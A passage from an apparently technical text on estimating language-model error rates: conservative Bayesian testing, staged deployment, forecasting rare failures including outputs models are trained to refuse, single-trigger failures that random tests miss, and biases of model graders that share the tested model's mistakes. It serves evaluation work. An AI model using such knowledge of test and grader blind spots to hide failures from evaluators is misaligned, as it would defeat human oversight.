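All these calculations assume that the test is the only evidence, but often it isn't. Laplace used his rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, then added that the odds were far better for someone who understood what makes it rise. An evaluator who knows how a system works may likewise have good reasons to expect few failures. It is hard to take those reasons into account without adding beliefs that nobody can defend, and specifying a full prior distribution tends to add them.

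Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The evaluator states a goal g, the error rate the developers set out to achieve, and the probability θ, judged before the test, that they have achieved it. The evaluator also sets a floor, the lowest error rate that is technically possible. In the main example by Zhao and colleagues, the goal is a death rate one hundredth of the human rate, θ is 90%, and the floor is one death in 10¹⁵ miles. The evaluator tests whether the death rate is below a limit u, which in this example is the human rate.

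Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method selects the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. For a clean test, it is possible to find this prior by reasoning about where each part of the probability does the claim least good:

- The 90% lies at or below g. Clean results favor the lowest rates most, so the least helpful place for the 90% is exactly at g.
- The other 10% lies above g. Any part of it between g and u would support the claim, so all of it must go above u.
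- Clean results count least against the lowest of the rates above u, so the whole 10% goes just above u.

Only two possible rates remain, and Bayes' rule gives

confidence that p is at most u = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − u)ⁿ ]

For the cars, the method reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million. If θ is only 10%, it takes 476 million miles. The method takes θ as given, so it is conservative only in how it fills in what the evaluator has not specified.

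In the running example, suppose the company wants an error rate below 0.1% and the developers aimed for 0.01%. The rule of three requires 2,995 error-free answers. The table gives the conservative results for the same two rates.

| Confidence before the test that the model meets the 0.01% goal | Confidence after 1,000 clean answers that the rate is below 0.1% | Clean answers needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
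| 90% | 96% | about 830 |
| 50% | 71% | about 3,270 |
| 10% | 21% | about 5,710 |

In the first row, the evaluator was already 90% confident that the model was ten times better than it had to be, and 1,000 answers without an error raised that confidence by only about six percentage points.

The method has two other limits. No amount of testing without failures supports a claim stricter than the goal, because the evaluator has given no reason to think the error rate is any lower. Failures also greatly increase the testing required. According to the same theorem, a single death would raise the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the classical requirement would rise only from 275 million to about 435 million. After a death, the least favorable prior moves the 90% from the goal down to the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the possibility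 that the cars are good. With 43 deaths, the conservative method needs 79 billion miles to support a claim for which the RAND calculation needs five billion. Much of that increase comes from the choice of floor, which hardly matters when there are no deaths.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

If most of the confidence comes from θ, an evaluator has to be able to justify θ. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, an extended version of the earlier paper, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose starting with the historical fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and, after long use, turned out to be as good as intended, out of all those that passed. The evaluator would then reduce that figure to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it again if the system ran without failure in simulation.

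Littlewood and Strigini examined this kind of argument in 1993 and found that it yields little. If a developer's last n products all met the goal, and the observer starts with a flat prior, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession again, applied to products instead of answers. Eight successes in a row give a chance of 90%. Establishing by testing alone that eight earlier models each had an error rate below 0.01% would take about 240,000 clean answers, and would reduce the number the company needs for the next model by only about 2,200. The argument makes sense only if the record already exists, for instance because people have used the earlier models for years and somebody has counted the errors.

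The new product must also be similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineering has no measure of similarity that would settle whether it is. A bridge designer can make a beam stronger than necessary and rely on a smaller load being safer than a larger one. Software lacks this continuity, since a program can handle one input correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same.

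A better source of prior confidence is a part of the system simple enough to verify. In the car example, Zhao and colleagues base the 90% on a separate safety system that doesn't use machine learning and only has to bring the car to a safe stop. They don't claim that current cars justify that figure, and they say that how to justify strong enough prior beliefs is still an unsolved problem. A company with a question-answering model could do something similar for a narrow class of errors, for example by checking every drug dose against a published table. It has no comparable check for questions in general, so 90% confidence in a general service would mostly be an opinion about the developer. A buyer who doesn't share that opinion should go back to the rule of three.

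### When a clean record stops being good news

The calculations so far also assume that the tests are independent. Clusters of failures would suggest that they aren't, but an evaluator can't look for clusters when no test has failed.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative method to an evaluator who doubts that test results are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the failure probability and the chance that one failure follows another. The evaluator states a probability that results are positively correlated, so that failures and successes each come in runs. In their first example, an evaluator is 75% confident before testing that a safety system fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the tests are independent, confidence in that claim rises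 steadily toward certainty as more tests pass. If the evaluator has some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first and then falls, even though no test fails.

Confidence falls because, as the clean run grows, easy tests or missed failures become a more likely explanation for it than chance. A system that fails once in 100,000 independent demands has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million without a failure. A worse system would easily complete them if the tests were all of an easy kind, or if the checker missed its failures. Salako and Zhao even find cases in which a few failures would have left the assessor more confident than none, because failures show that the tests can produce them.

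Confidence declines partly because the method conservatively rules out the possibility that the system is better than its goal. If the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults at all, confidence no longer falls, but it still levels off. With a 70% prior probability of a faultless system and a 10% probability of positive correlation, confidence isn't guaranteed to exceed 87.5%, however many tests the system passes. More tests of the same kind won't resolve the remaining doubt, so the assessor needs separate evidence that the questions are hard enough and that the grader would have detected a wrong answer.

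### Staged deployment

A company that can't afford to grade three million answers may build the rest of its confidence after release. It gives a few users access to the model, watches for errors, and adds more users as the model's error-free record grows.

Doubling the record at each stage takes the company from 1,000 clean answers to just over a million in ten stages. With a flat prior, each stage has about an even chance of being clean, so the chance that all ten are clean is about 1 in 1,000, the same as if the company had released the model to everyone at once. Staging only reduces the number of errors that occur before somebody can react. If the error rate is at the rule-of-three limit of 3/n, a stage of n further answers will contain about three errors on average, and the company can stop there. At that rate, a full release right after the first 1,000 answers would produce about 3,000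 errors. This protection depends on noticing the errors, which is harder in use than in a test because users don't usually grade the answers.

Prior confidence in the model improves the odds the company can claim for a failure-free stage. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve for the lowest probability that the next m uses will be free of failures, given a clean record and a partly specified prior. If the company starts out 90% confident that the model meets the 0.01% goal and then sees 1,000 clean answers, their formula gives at least an 88% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean. The worst-case prior for this prediction differs from the one for a claim about the error rate, and Zhao and colleagues (2020) warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different claim leads to overly optimistic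 results. The stages can't keep growing without failures, because a model exactly at the goal would still give about 100 wrong answers in a million. The company therefore has to decide in advance how many errors it will tolerate.

Developers often update a model between stages, and the clean record belongs to the old version. The 2020 paper calculates how much of that record carries over to the new version, again for cars. Suppose the old version has driven its required 69 million miles without a death. If the evaluator is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the evaluator started with 90% confidence that the old version met a very strict goal, but has assumed only that the new one is probably no worse. If the evidence behind the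 90% applies equally to the new version, the evaluator can start with the same 90% confidence and assess the new version from the beginning in 69 million miles.

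## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

After 1,000 correct answers in a row, the rule of three still allows up to 3,000 wrong answers in the company's million. The limit is this high partly because each test recorded only that the answer was right. The model might answer two questions correctly in the test, yet fail one of them once in fifty attempts and the other once in a billion. An evaluator who can measure that difference learns something even from a test with no failures. Several methods therefore replace the right-or-wrong result with a graded measure and use it to estimate failure rates far below 1 in 1,000.

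### Asking the same question many times

The simplest graded quantity is e(x), the model's chance of getting question x wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) generalizes it to the elicitation probability, the chance that a fixed input produces the behavior the evaluator is looking for.

An evaluator can measure how often a model fails on a particular prompt by asking the same question repeatedly. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, did this with four older or small models and about 90 prompts on safety and security. With three answers per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 answers per prompt, every model had fewer prompts with no failures than it had with three. Such a drop is expected even if the failure rate stays the same,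 because each additional answer is another chance to fail. If a model fails on a prompt 2% of the time, three answers will all be acceptable in 94% of tests, but 100 answers will all be acceptable in only 13%. The drop is therefore not evidence that the short test underestimated the average failure rate. The longer test does help evaluators distinguish prompts on which a model fails occasionally from those on which it almost never fails.

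Broadwater also uses the measured rates to project failures in use, but the projection holds only for a service that receives those 90 prompts equally often.

An evaluator can't measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure from a hundred answers. But a language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular output to get the exact chance of that output from a single run, even if it is one in a trillion. This requires access to the token probabilities, which not every developer provides. The calculation also covers only one wording, and most wrong answers can be worded in many ways.

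### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, use elicitation probabilities to forecast the worst question that a model will meet in use. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Draw test questions from the same population as the questions in use, and measure the elicitation probability e(x) of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log e(x)), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the extrapolation can't produce an impossible value.
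3. For each of the ten highest scores, find the share S of test questions that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000, this is 0.1% for the highest score and 1% for the tenth. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through the ten points. The slope a is negative, because fewer questions reach the higher scores.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of questions in use. The score Q at that point satisfies −log n = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a.
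5. Convert Q back to a probability, exp(−exp(−Q)). This is the forecast for the highest elicitation probability among n questions.

The paper's formula in step 4 has a minus sign in front of b, which doesn't follow from the equation before it and appears to be a misprint.

Suppose the company's 1,000 questions produced no failures. On the fitted line, the top 1% of questions have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% have a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. These two points give a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

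| Number of questions | Score Q | Forecast for the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

With the sign as printed, the last forecast would be 99.7%.

The worst question in the million would thus have a 6.5% chance of a wrong answer. Many others would have smaller chances. Together, the chances along the line give about 1.3 expected wrong answers and a 74% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the risk across all queries can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure.

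An estimate of 1.3 wrong answers is far more useful than a limit of 3,000, but most of the estimate depends on the straight line. About 90% of the expected failures would come from the riskiest 0.1% of questions, and a test of 1,000 questions contains, on average, one of these.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls along a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with the training of language models. Performance improves predictably with more computation in training, and drawing more questions resembles a longer search for the worst one. This argument is a reason to try a straight line, but experiments have to show whether it fits.

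The main experiments covered outputs that developers train models to refuse. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 such outputs, and the researchers split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and large sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployment. They then compared the forecast from each small set with the highest elicitation probability in a large one.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude with 1,000 queries.

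For comparison, the researchers also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determined the shape of the tail. This approach, which they call the log-normal method, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a model that should have stayed in testing.

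Most of these experiments used the probability that the model would produce one exact wording. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a key term. There, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

Producing and grading a hundred answers to each of 1,000 questions takes a lot of work, though, as much as one answer to each of 100,000 different questions. If those 100,000 answers were all correct, the rule of three would lower the limit to 30 wrong answers in a million without extrapolation. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the work by stopping early on questions that are unlikely to reach the top ten. Without such savings or access to token probabilities, the company would often do better to ask more questions.

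The method also assumes that the test and later use draw queries from the same population, which the experiments guaranteed by splitting one set of queries. The experiments covered increases in scale of up to about a thousandfold. The researchers expect the line to extend to billions of queries but have not checked, because measuring the true failure rate at that scale would cost too much.

### Importance sampling

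An evaluator who suspects where the failures are can test those inputs more heavily, then adjust the estimated error rate to account for the oversampling. Suppose that 0.1% of the company's questions are about children's drug doses, and that the model gets 1% of these wrong and makes no other errors. The error rate is 1 in 100,000, or ten wrong answers in the million. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about one dose question and almost certainly no failure.

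The evaluator instead draws 500 dose questions and 500 others, and finds five failures among the dose questions. Dose questions are 500 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

This is importance sampling. If w(x) is the share of input x in the target population and r(x) its share in the test, then

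p = Σ w(x) · e(x) = Σ r(x) · [w(x)/r(x)] · e(x)

so an evaluator who weights each failure by w(x)/r(x) gets the right answer on average, provided that the test can include every input on which the model might fail.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single test if the evaluator has suspected the wrong inputs. Suppose the model also fails on 1 in 20,000 of the other questions, raising the true total to about 60 wrong answers in the million. A sample of 500 other questions misses these failures 97.5% of the time, and the estimate stays near ten. In the remaining 2.5% of tests, the sample includes a failure with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 2,000. The average over all such tests is 60, but hardly any single test gives an estimate near 60.

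### Learning where failures are likely

Choosing inputs by hand takes knowledge that evaluators often lack. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict failures instead. They tested AI agents that controlled a simulated car and a simulated human body that had to stay standing. After fewer than 300,000 attempts in training, the typical standing agent fell once in 110,000 attempts. These falls were too rare to provide examples for the predictor, so the researchers trained it on records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often during training.

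The search for a failure drew many starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. It typically took 5 attempts for the car, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and 33 for the standing agent, compared with 110,000. Across the agents tested, the median reduction in attempts was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for standing.

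To estimate the failure rate, the researchers used the predictor for importance sampling. They selected starting positions in proportion to the square root of the predicted risk, which gives the most precise estimate if the predictor is accurate, and weighted the failures to correct for the uneven sampling. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of trials took 750 attempts instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the standing agent. These reductions, by factors of 14 and 34, are much smaller than those for finding a failure, because an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first one.

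The predictor also helped the researchers choose between agents. In random testing, 36 of 50 versions of the standing agent never failed, so the researchers had no basis for ranking those 36. With the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The approach assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to the final one. The predictor has to rank the starting positions by risk reasonably well, but it can get the overall level of risk wrong because the weights correct for that. If the final agent has a new kind of failure to which the predictor assigns a low probability, the estimate will usually be too low. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside and using its result if it finds several failures. Running both takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

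A company that keeps graded errors from an older model could train a similar predictor for its chatbot. The precaution would be especially worthwhile for a chatbot, because a new language model may have been trained on different data and may make different mistakes.

### Estimates from a model's internal activity

For some failures, finding even one example is too hard. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but we can easily estimate the string's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the outputs as random.

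Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, compared two methods for estimating the probability of failures too rare to appear in a test. Importance sampling needs examples of the failure, but activation extrapolation doesn't. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally on the way to its output. An evaluator records them for random inputs, fits a probability distribution to them or to the output scores computed from them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output.

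The paper's main extrapolation method splits the activations recorded for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the fraction of these combinations that produce the rare output. This calculation assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger assumption than that they are uncorrelated.

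The test used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text. For each model and kind of text, Wu and Hilton chose 256 tokens that the model produced with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Both versions of importance sampling did better than recombining activations. A simple bell-curve extrapolation was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token.

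That ranking depended on adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know in practice. Wu and Hilton made this adjustment because importance sampling often finds no example and returns an estimate of zero, for which their measure of error is infinite.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Their measure of error gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, and the user can set how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. They also corrected a bug in the published code for recombining activations.

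They added their own method, based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the rare output. It then copies and randomly varies those to get back to 2,000, and repeats the process. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so about 23 rounds are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion.

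The table gives the average error by number of layers, where lower is better. For importance sampling, it shows the better of the two versions in each case.

| Method | Over- and underestimates cost about the same (1, 2, 4 layers) | Underestimates cost more (1, 2, 4 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 225, 443, 380 | 83,800, 285,000, 279,000 |
| Recombined activations | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
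| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

Importance sampling, which performed best in 2024, now came last. The size of its deficit partly depends on the penalty that Parulekar and Liu chose for estimates of zero, and the bug fix helped its main rival. But a method that often estimates a rare failure's probability as zero would be of little use to an evaluator worried about that failure.

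The best method depends on how bad each kind of error is. Recombining activations tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities, which is an advantage when underestimates are worse than overestimates. Wu and Hilton used a measure of this kind, in which a tenfold underestimate counts almost five times as much as a tenfold overestimate. Multilevel splitting is less biased, but it sometimes gives estimates that are far too low, and it takes 300 to 400 times as long as recombination.

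Even multilevel splitting's lead at equal compute is uncertain. The 4.3 billion reference runs produce a one-in-a-billion output only about four times, so the reference value has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the least reliable reference values, their method no longer beat recombination in every model.

Their estimates can also depend heavily on the assumed shape of a tail. In a small follow-up test on three kinds of text, they varied the distribution fitted to the activations. On the hardest kind, random strings of hexadecimal characters, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a bell curve, while none were with the heaviest-tailed distribution they tried. The choice made little difference on the other two kinds, but an evaluator without reference values would not know whether it mattered for a given kind of text.

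All this evidence comes from models with at most four layers that were given random text and produced single-token outputs, so the same ranking may not hold for a commercial chatbot's wrong answers.

### A failure with a single trigger

Suppose the company's model answers wrongly whenever a question contains a particular product code, and the code appears in 1 of every 100,000 questions. The code will cause about ten wrong answers per million questions. A random test of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of not including the code.

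Asking those 1,000 questions 100 times each doesn't help, because none of them contains the code. Asking 100,000 different questions once each would take the same effort and give a 63% chance that at least one contains the code.

The straight-line forecast does no better. If the ordinary questions are very safe, with the top 1% at an elicitation probability of one in a trillion and the top 0.1% at one in ten billion, extending that line to a million questions gives the worst one a chance of failure of about 1 in 600,000. But about ten of the million are certain to fail. The ten highest scores came from questions without the code, so they contain no information about it. The method needs a smooth tail, in which moderately risky questions lead up to the very risky ones, and here there are no questions between the very safe ones and those certain to fail.

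If a model fails only when a question contains a particular code, an evaluator using importance sampling would have to include that code often enough to see the model fail. A search can't approach the code gradually if similar codes don't cause failures. A failure predictor trained on older models would miss the failure unless those models had the same fault. Extrapolating from activations might work if ordinary questions partly activated whatever causes the failure, but not if that part of the model stays inactive until the code appears. Failures confined to a small, isolated set of inputs are a general problem for testing, as are changes in what users ask, which could suddenly make the code common.

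A high forecast is therefore more useful than a low one. If the line predicts that the model will probably fail on at least one of the million questions, the company can examine its highest-scoring questions, write similar ones and see whether the model fails on them. A low forecast can't be checked this way, and is only as reliable as the assumption that the untested questions resemble the tested ones.

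## Errors in the answer key and the grader

The calculations so far have counted an answer as wrong whenever the grader marked it wrong. But if a model is nearly always right, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the model's, and a larger test doesn't lower the grader's error rate.

### From the observed error rate to the true one

A grader fails a correct answer with probability a, the false-fail rate, and passes a wrong one with probability b, the false-pass rate. If the model's true error rate is p, the failures in a test are a mixture of wrong answers that the grader caught, a share p(1 − b) of all answers, and correct answers that it failed, a share (1 − p)a. On average, the observed error rate r is therefore

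r = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

and solving for p gives

p = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works as long as a + b is below 1. At a + b = 1, the grader fails wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones, so its verdicts contain no information about p.

Suppose the company has a language model grade 1,000 answers and the grader marks 50 of them wrong, so r is 5%. The table gives the corrected error rate for different graders.

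| False-fail rate a | b = 0% | b = 20% | b = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| 3% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 4% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With b at 20%, raising a from 3% to 4% halves the estimate, from 26,000 wrong answers in the million to 13,000, and raising a to 5% reduces it to zero. With a at 3%, doubling b from 20% to 40% raises the estimate by only about a third. The estimate depends mostly on a, the false-fail rate, because a good model gives far more correct answers than wrong ones. At a = 3% and b = 20%, the 1,000 answers include about 26 wrong ones and 974 correct ones. The grader fails about 21 of the wrong answers and 29 of the correct ones, so more than half of the 50 answers it fails are correct.

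The bias reverses for a worse model. The observed error rate is too high when p is below a/(a + b), which is 13% for this grader, and too low when p is above it. Uncorrected grades therefore make good models look worse than they are and bad models look better.

In the running example, with 20 failures in 1,000 answers, a false-fail rate (a) of 2% would account for every failure. If a test of 1,000 answers has no failures, a must be very low, because a grader that failed even 0.5% of correct answers would have less than a 1% chance of passing 1,000 in a row. The remaining concern is the false-pass rate, b. The rule of three limits the rate of failures the grader would catch, p(1 − b), to 0.3%, so the limit on the true error rate, p, is 0.3%/(1 − b). That limit is 0.6% if the grader misses half of all wrong answers, and there is no limit if it misses all of them.

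### Measuring the grader

An evaluator can estimate a and b by having people check a set of answers that the grader has also judged. The estimate of a is the share of correct answers that the grader failed, and the estimate of b is the share of wrong answers that it passed. Both estimates come from finite samples, which adds to the uncertainty about p. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. In the notation used here, the variance behind it is

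Variance of p̂ = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² · a(1 − a)/m_c + p² · b(1 − b)/m_w ] / (1 − a − b)²

where people have checked m_c correct answers and m_w wrong ones. The first term comes from the test, and the other two from measuring the grader.

Suppose people check 100 correct answers, of which the grader failed 3, and 100 wrong ones, of which it passed 20. The corrected estimate is again 2.6%. If a and b were known exactly, the 95% interval would run from about 0.8% to 4.4%. Because they are estimated from only 200 checks, the interval widens to 0% to 6.6% under the formula used by Lee and colleagues. Grading more answers by machine would barely narrow this interval, because almost all of the variance now comes from the estimate of a, the rate at which the grader fails correct answers.

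The company can reduce the standard error from 2.3 points to 1.9 by dividing its 200 checks differently. Since p is small, the term for b has little effect, and a rule that Lee and colleagues derive would assign about 176 checks to correct answers and 24 to wrong ones.

In simulations with a = 10% and b = 30%, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two biases canceled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' responses, the correction removed most of the bias in a model grader's estimates of how often each of six models would win, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

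Correcting machine grades requires people to check some answers, and those people could grade the test themselves instead. Lee and colleagues work out when corrected machine grades are more precise than human grades alone, assuming the same number of human checks and unlimited machine grading. If the grader's two error rates, a and b, are equal, they have to be below about 15% for a model that is wrong half the time, and below about 1.9% for a model that is wrong 2% of the time. A grader for a very good model therefore has to make mistakes less often than the model does. None of the seven model graders tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

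When failures are few, it takes less work to have people check every answer that the grader failed. In the example, they check 50 answers and find that about 29 are correct, leaving 21 real errors. The calculation then no longer needs the false-fail rate. Dividing 21 by 1 − b allows for the wrong answers that the grader passed and brings the total back to 26. If people also check 100 wrong answers to estimate b, the margin of error is about 1.1 points, nearly as small as if they graded all 1,000 answers.

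Finding 100 wrong answers is hard when the model gives only 26 in 1,000. The evaluator would have to take them from other models or write them on purpose, and then assume that the grader marks them correct as often as it does this model's mistakes.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine human and machine grades doesn't estimate a and b at all. People grade a random sample of the model's answers, the grader judges the same sample and a much larger one, and the difference between its two failure rates adjusts the human result:

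p̂ = h + λ(r_large − r_sample)

Here h is the error rate that people found in the sample, and r_sample and r_large are the failure rates, according to the grader, on the sample and on the larger set. With λ = 1, this is prediction-powered inference (PPI). A refined version, PPI++, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Suppose people mark 5 of 200 answers wrong, or 2.5%. The grader marks 11 of the same 200 wrong, or 5.5%, but only 5% of 1,000 other answers. The 200 answers seem to contain slightly more errors than usual, so prediction-powered inference lowers the estimated error rate from 2.5% to 2.0%.

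*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Its formulas give the following approximate margins for the example, where p is 2.6%, a is 3% and b is 20%.

| Method, with 200 human-graded answers and 1,000 more graded by machine | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±2.2 points |
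| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.9 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.34) | ±1.9 points |

Here the standard version is less precise than using the human grades alone. The machine grader and the human graders disagree on 3.4% of answers, which is more than the share the model gets wrong, so the adjustment adds more noise than it removes. PPI++ avoids this by giving the machine grades about a third of the weight, but even then a thousand machine grades narrow the margin of error by only 0.3 points.

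The Rogan-Gladen correction works with any mixture of correct and wrong answers in the human-graded sample, as long as the grader's error rate on each kind is the same in the sample as on the test. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, requires the sample to contain the same proportion of wrong answers as the test, apart from chance. Lee and colleagues simulated a test with 50% accuracy while varying the accuracy in the human-graded sample from 25% to 75%, and only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. Evaluators should therefore prefer PPI++ when people can grade a random sample of the test answers, and use the Rogan-Gladen correction when they have to rely on an older or specially collected set of graded answers.

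### One grader, several models

A company could save labor by applying the a and b it measured on last year's model to this year's, but the resulting error rate can be wrong if the grader performs differently on the new model's answers. Suppose a was 3% for the old model, but the new one writes longer answers and the grader wrongly fails 4% of its correct ones. If the grader fails 5% of the new model's answers overall, the old values give an error rate of 2.6%, twice the true 1.3%.

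In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows that this can reverse a comparison between two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam benchmark MMLU, and Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points. When Mistral Large graded the answers, the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared values of a and b put Qwen ahead by 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. When Gemma 4 31B graded them, the same correction put Qwen ahead by 22 points. The uncorrected grades also put Qwen ahead, but by only 12 to 13 points, so the correction made the error larger.

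The correction divides by 1 − a − b (Youden's index), so the effect of any mismatch in a or b grows as the index shrinks. For Mistral Large, the index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than chance. Measuring a and b separately for each model eliminated the confident wrong answer, but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate samples correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8.

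Fiedler recommends measuring the index for each model and not sharing a and b between models if it differs. But when two models are close, this check can miss a small bias that is still enough to produce a false winner. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the differences in the index were small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie.

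### Mistakes that the model and the grader share

The biology results also show that a grader's false-pass rate varies with the model being graded. Both graders passed Gemma's wrong answers especially often. The rate probably depends on how convincing a model's mistakes are and on whether the grader would make the same ones.

Suppose half of the company's 26 wrong answers come from false claims that the grading model also learned, perhaps from the same websites. The grader passes all 13 of those answers and catches 80% of the other 13, or 10.4 on average. If the evaluator measured the false-pass rate, b, as 20% on ordinary wrong answers and removed the false fails by hand, the corrected total would be 10.4/0.8 = 13, which leaves out all the shared mistakes. A larger test would only make the evaluator more confident in an estimate that is half the true rate. The actual false-pass rate on this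 model's answers is 60%, but the evaluator would need someone who knows the right answers to find that out.

Adding more model graders helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Some evidence suggests that models resemble one another more than people do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of AI reviewers raised overlapping criticisms 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. If models tend to notice the same problems, they probably tend to overlook the same ones too. But criticizing a research paper is far more open-ended than checking an answer, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often graders share a mistake.

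A grader may be less reliable when it comes from the same family as the model under test. In the ranking of agents described earlier, GPT-4o came first only when the judge was GPT-4o-mini. In Fiedler's results, however, Gemma 4 was slightly better than Mistral Large at judging Gemma 3's biology answers, even though Google developed both Gemma models.

### Wrong answer keys

A persuasive answer can't change what an answer key counts as correct, but the key can be wrong. A wrong entry fails models that answer correctly, and an ambiguous question may fail those that interpret it differently from its author. Both raise the false-fail rate.

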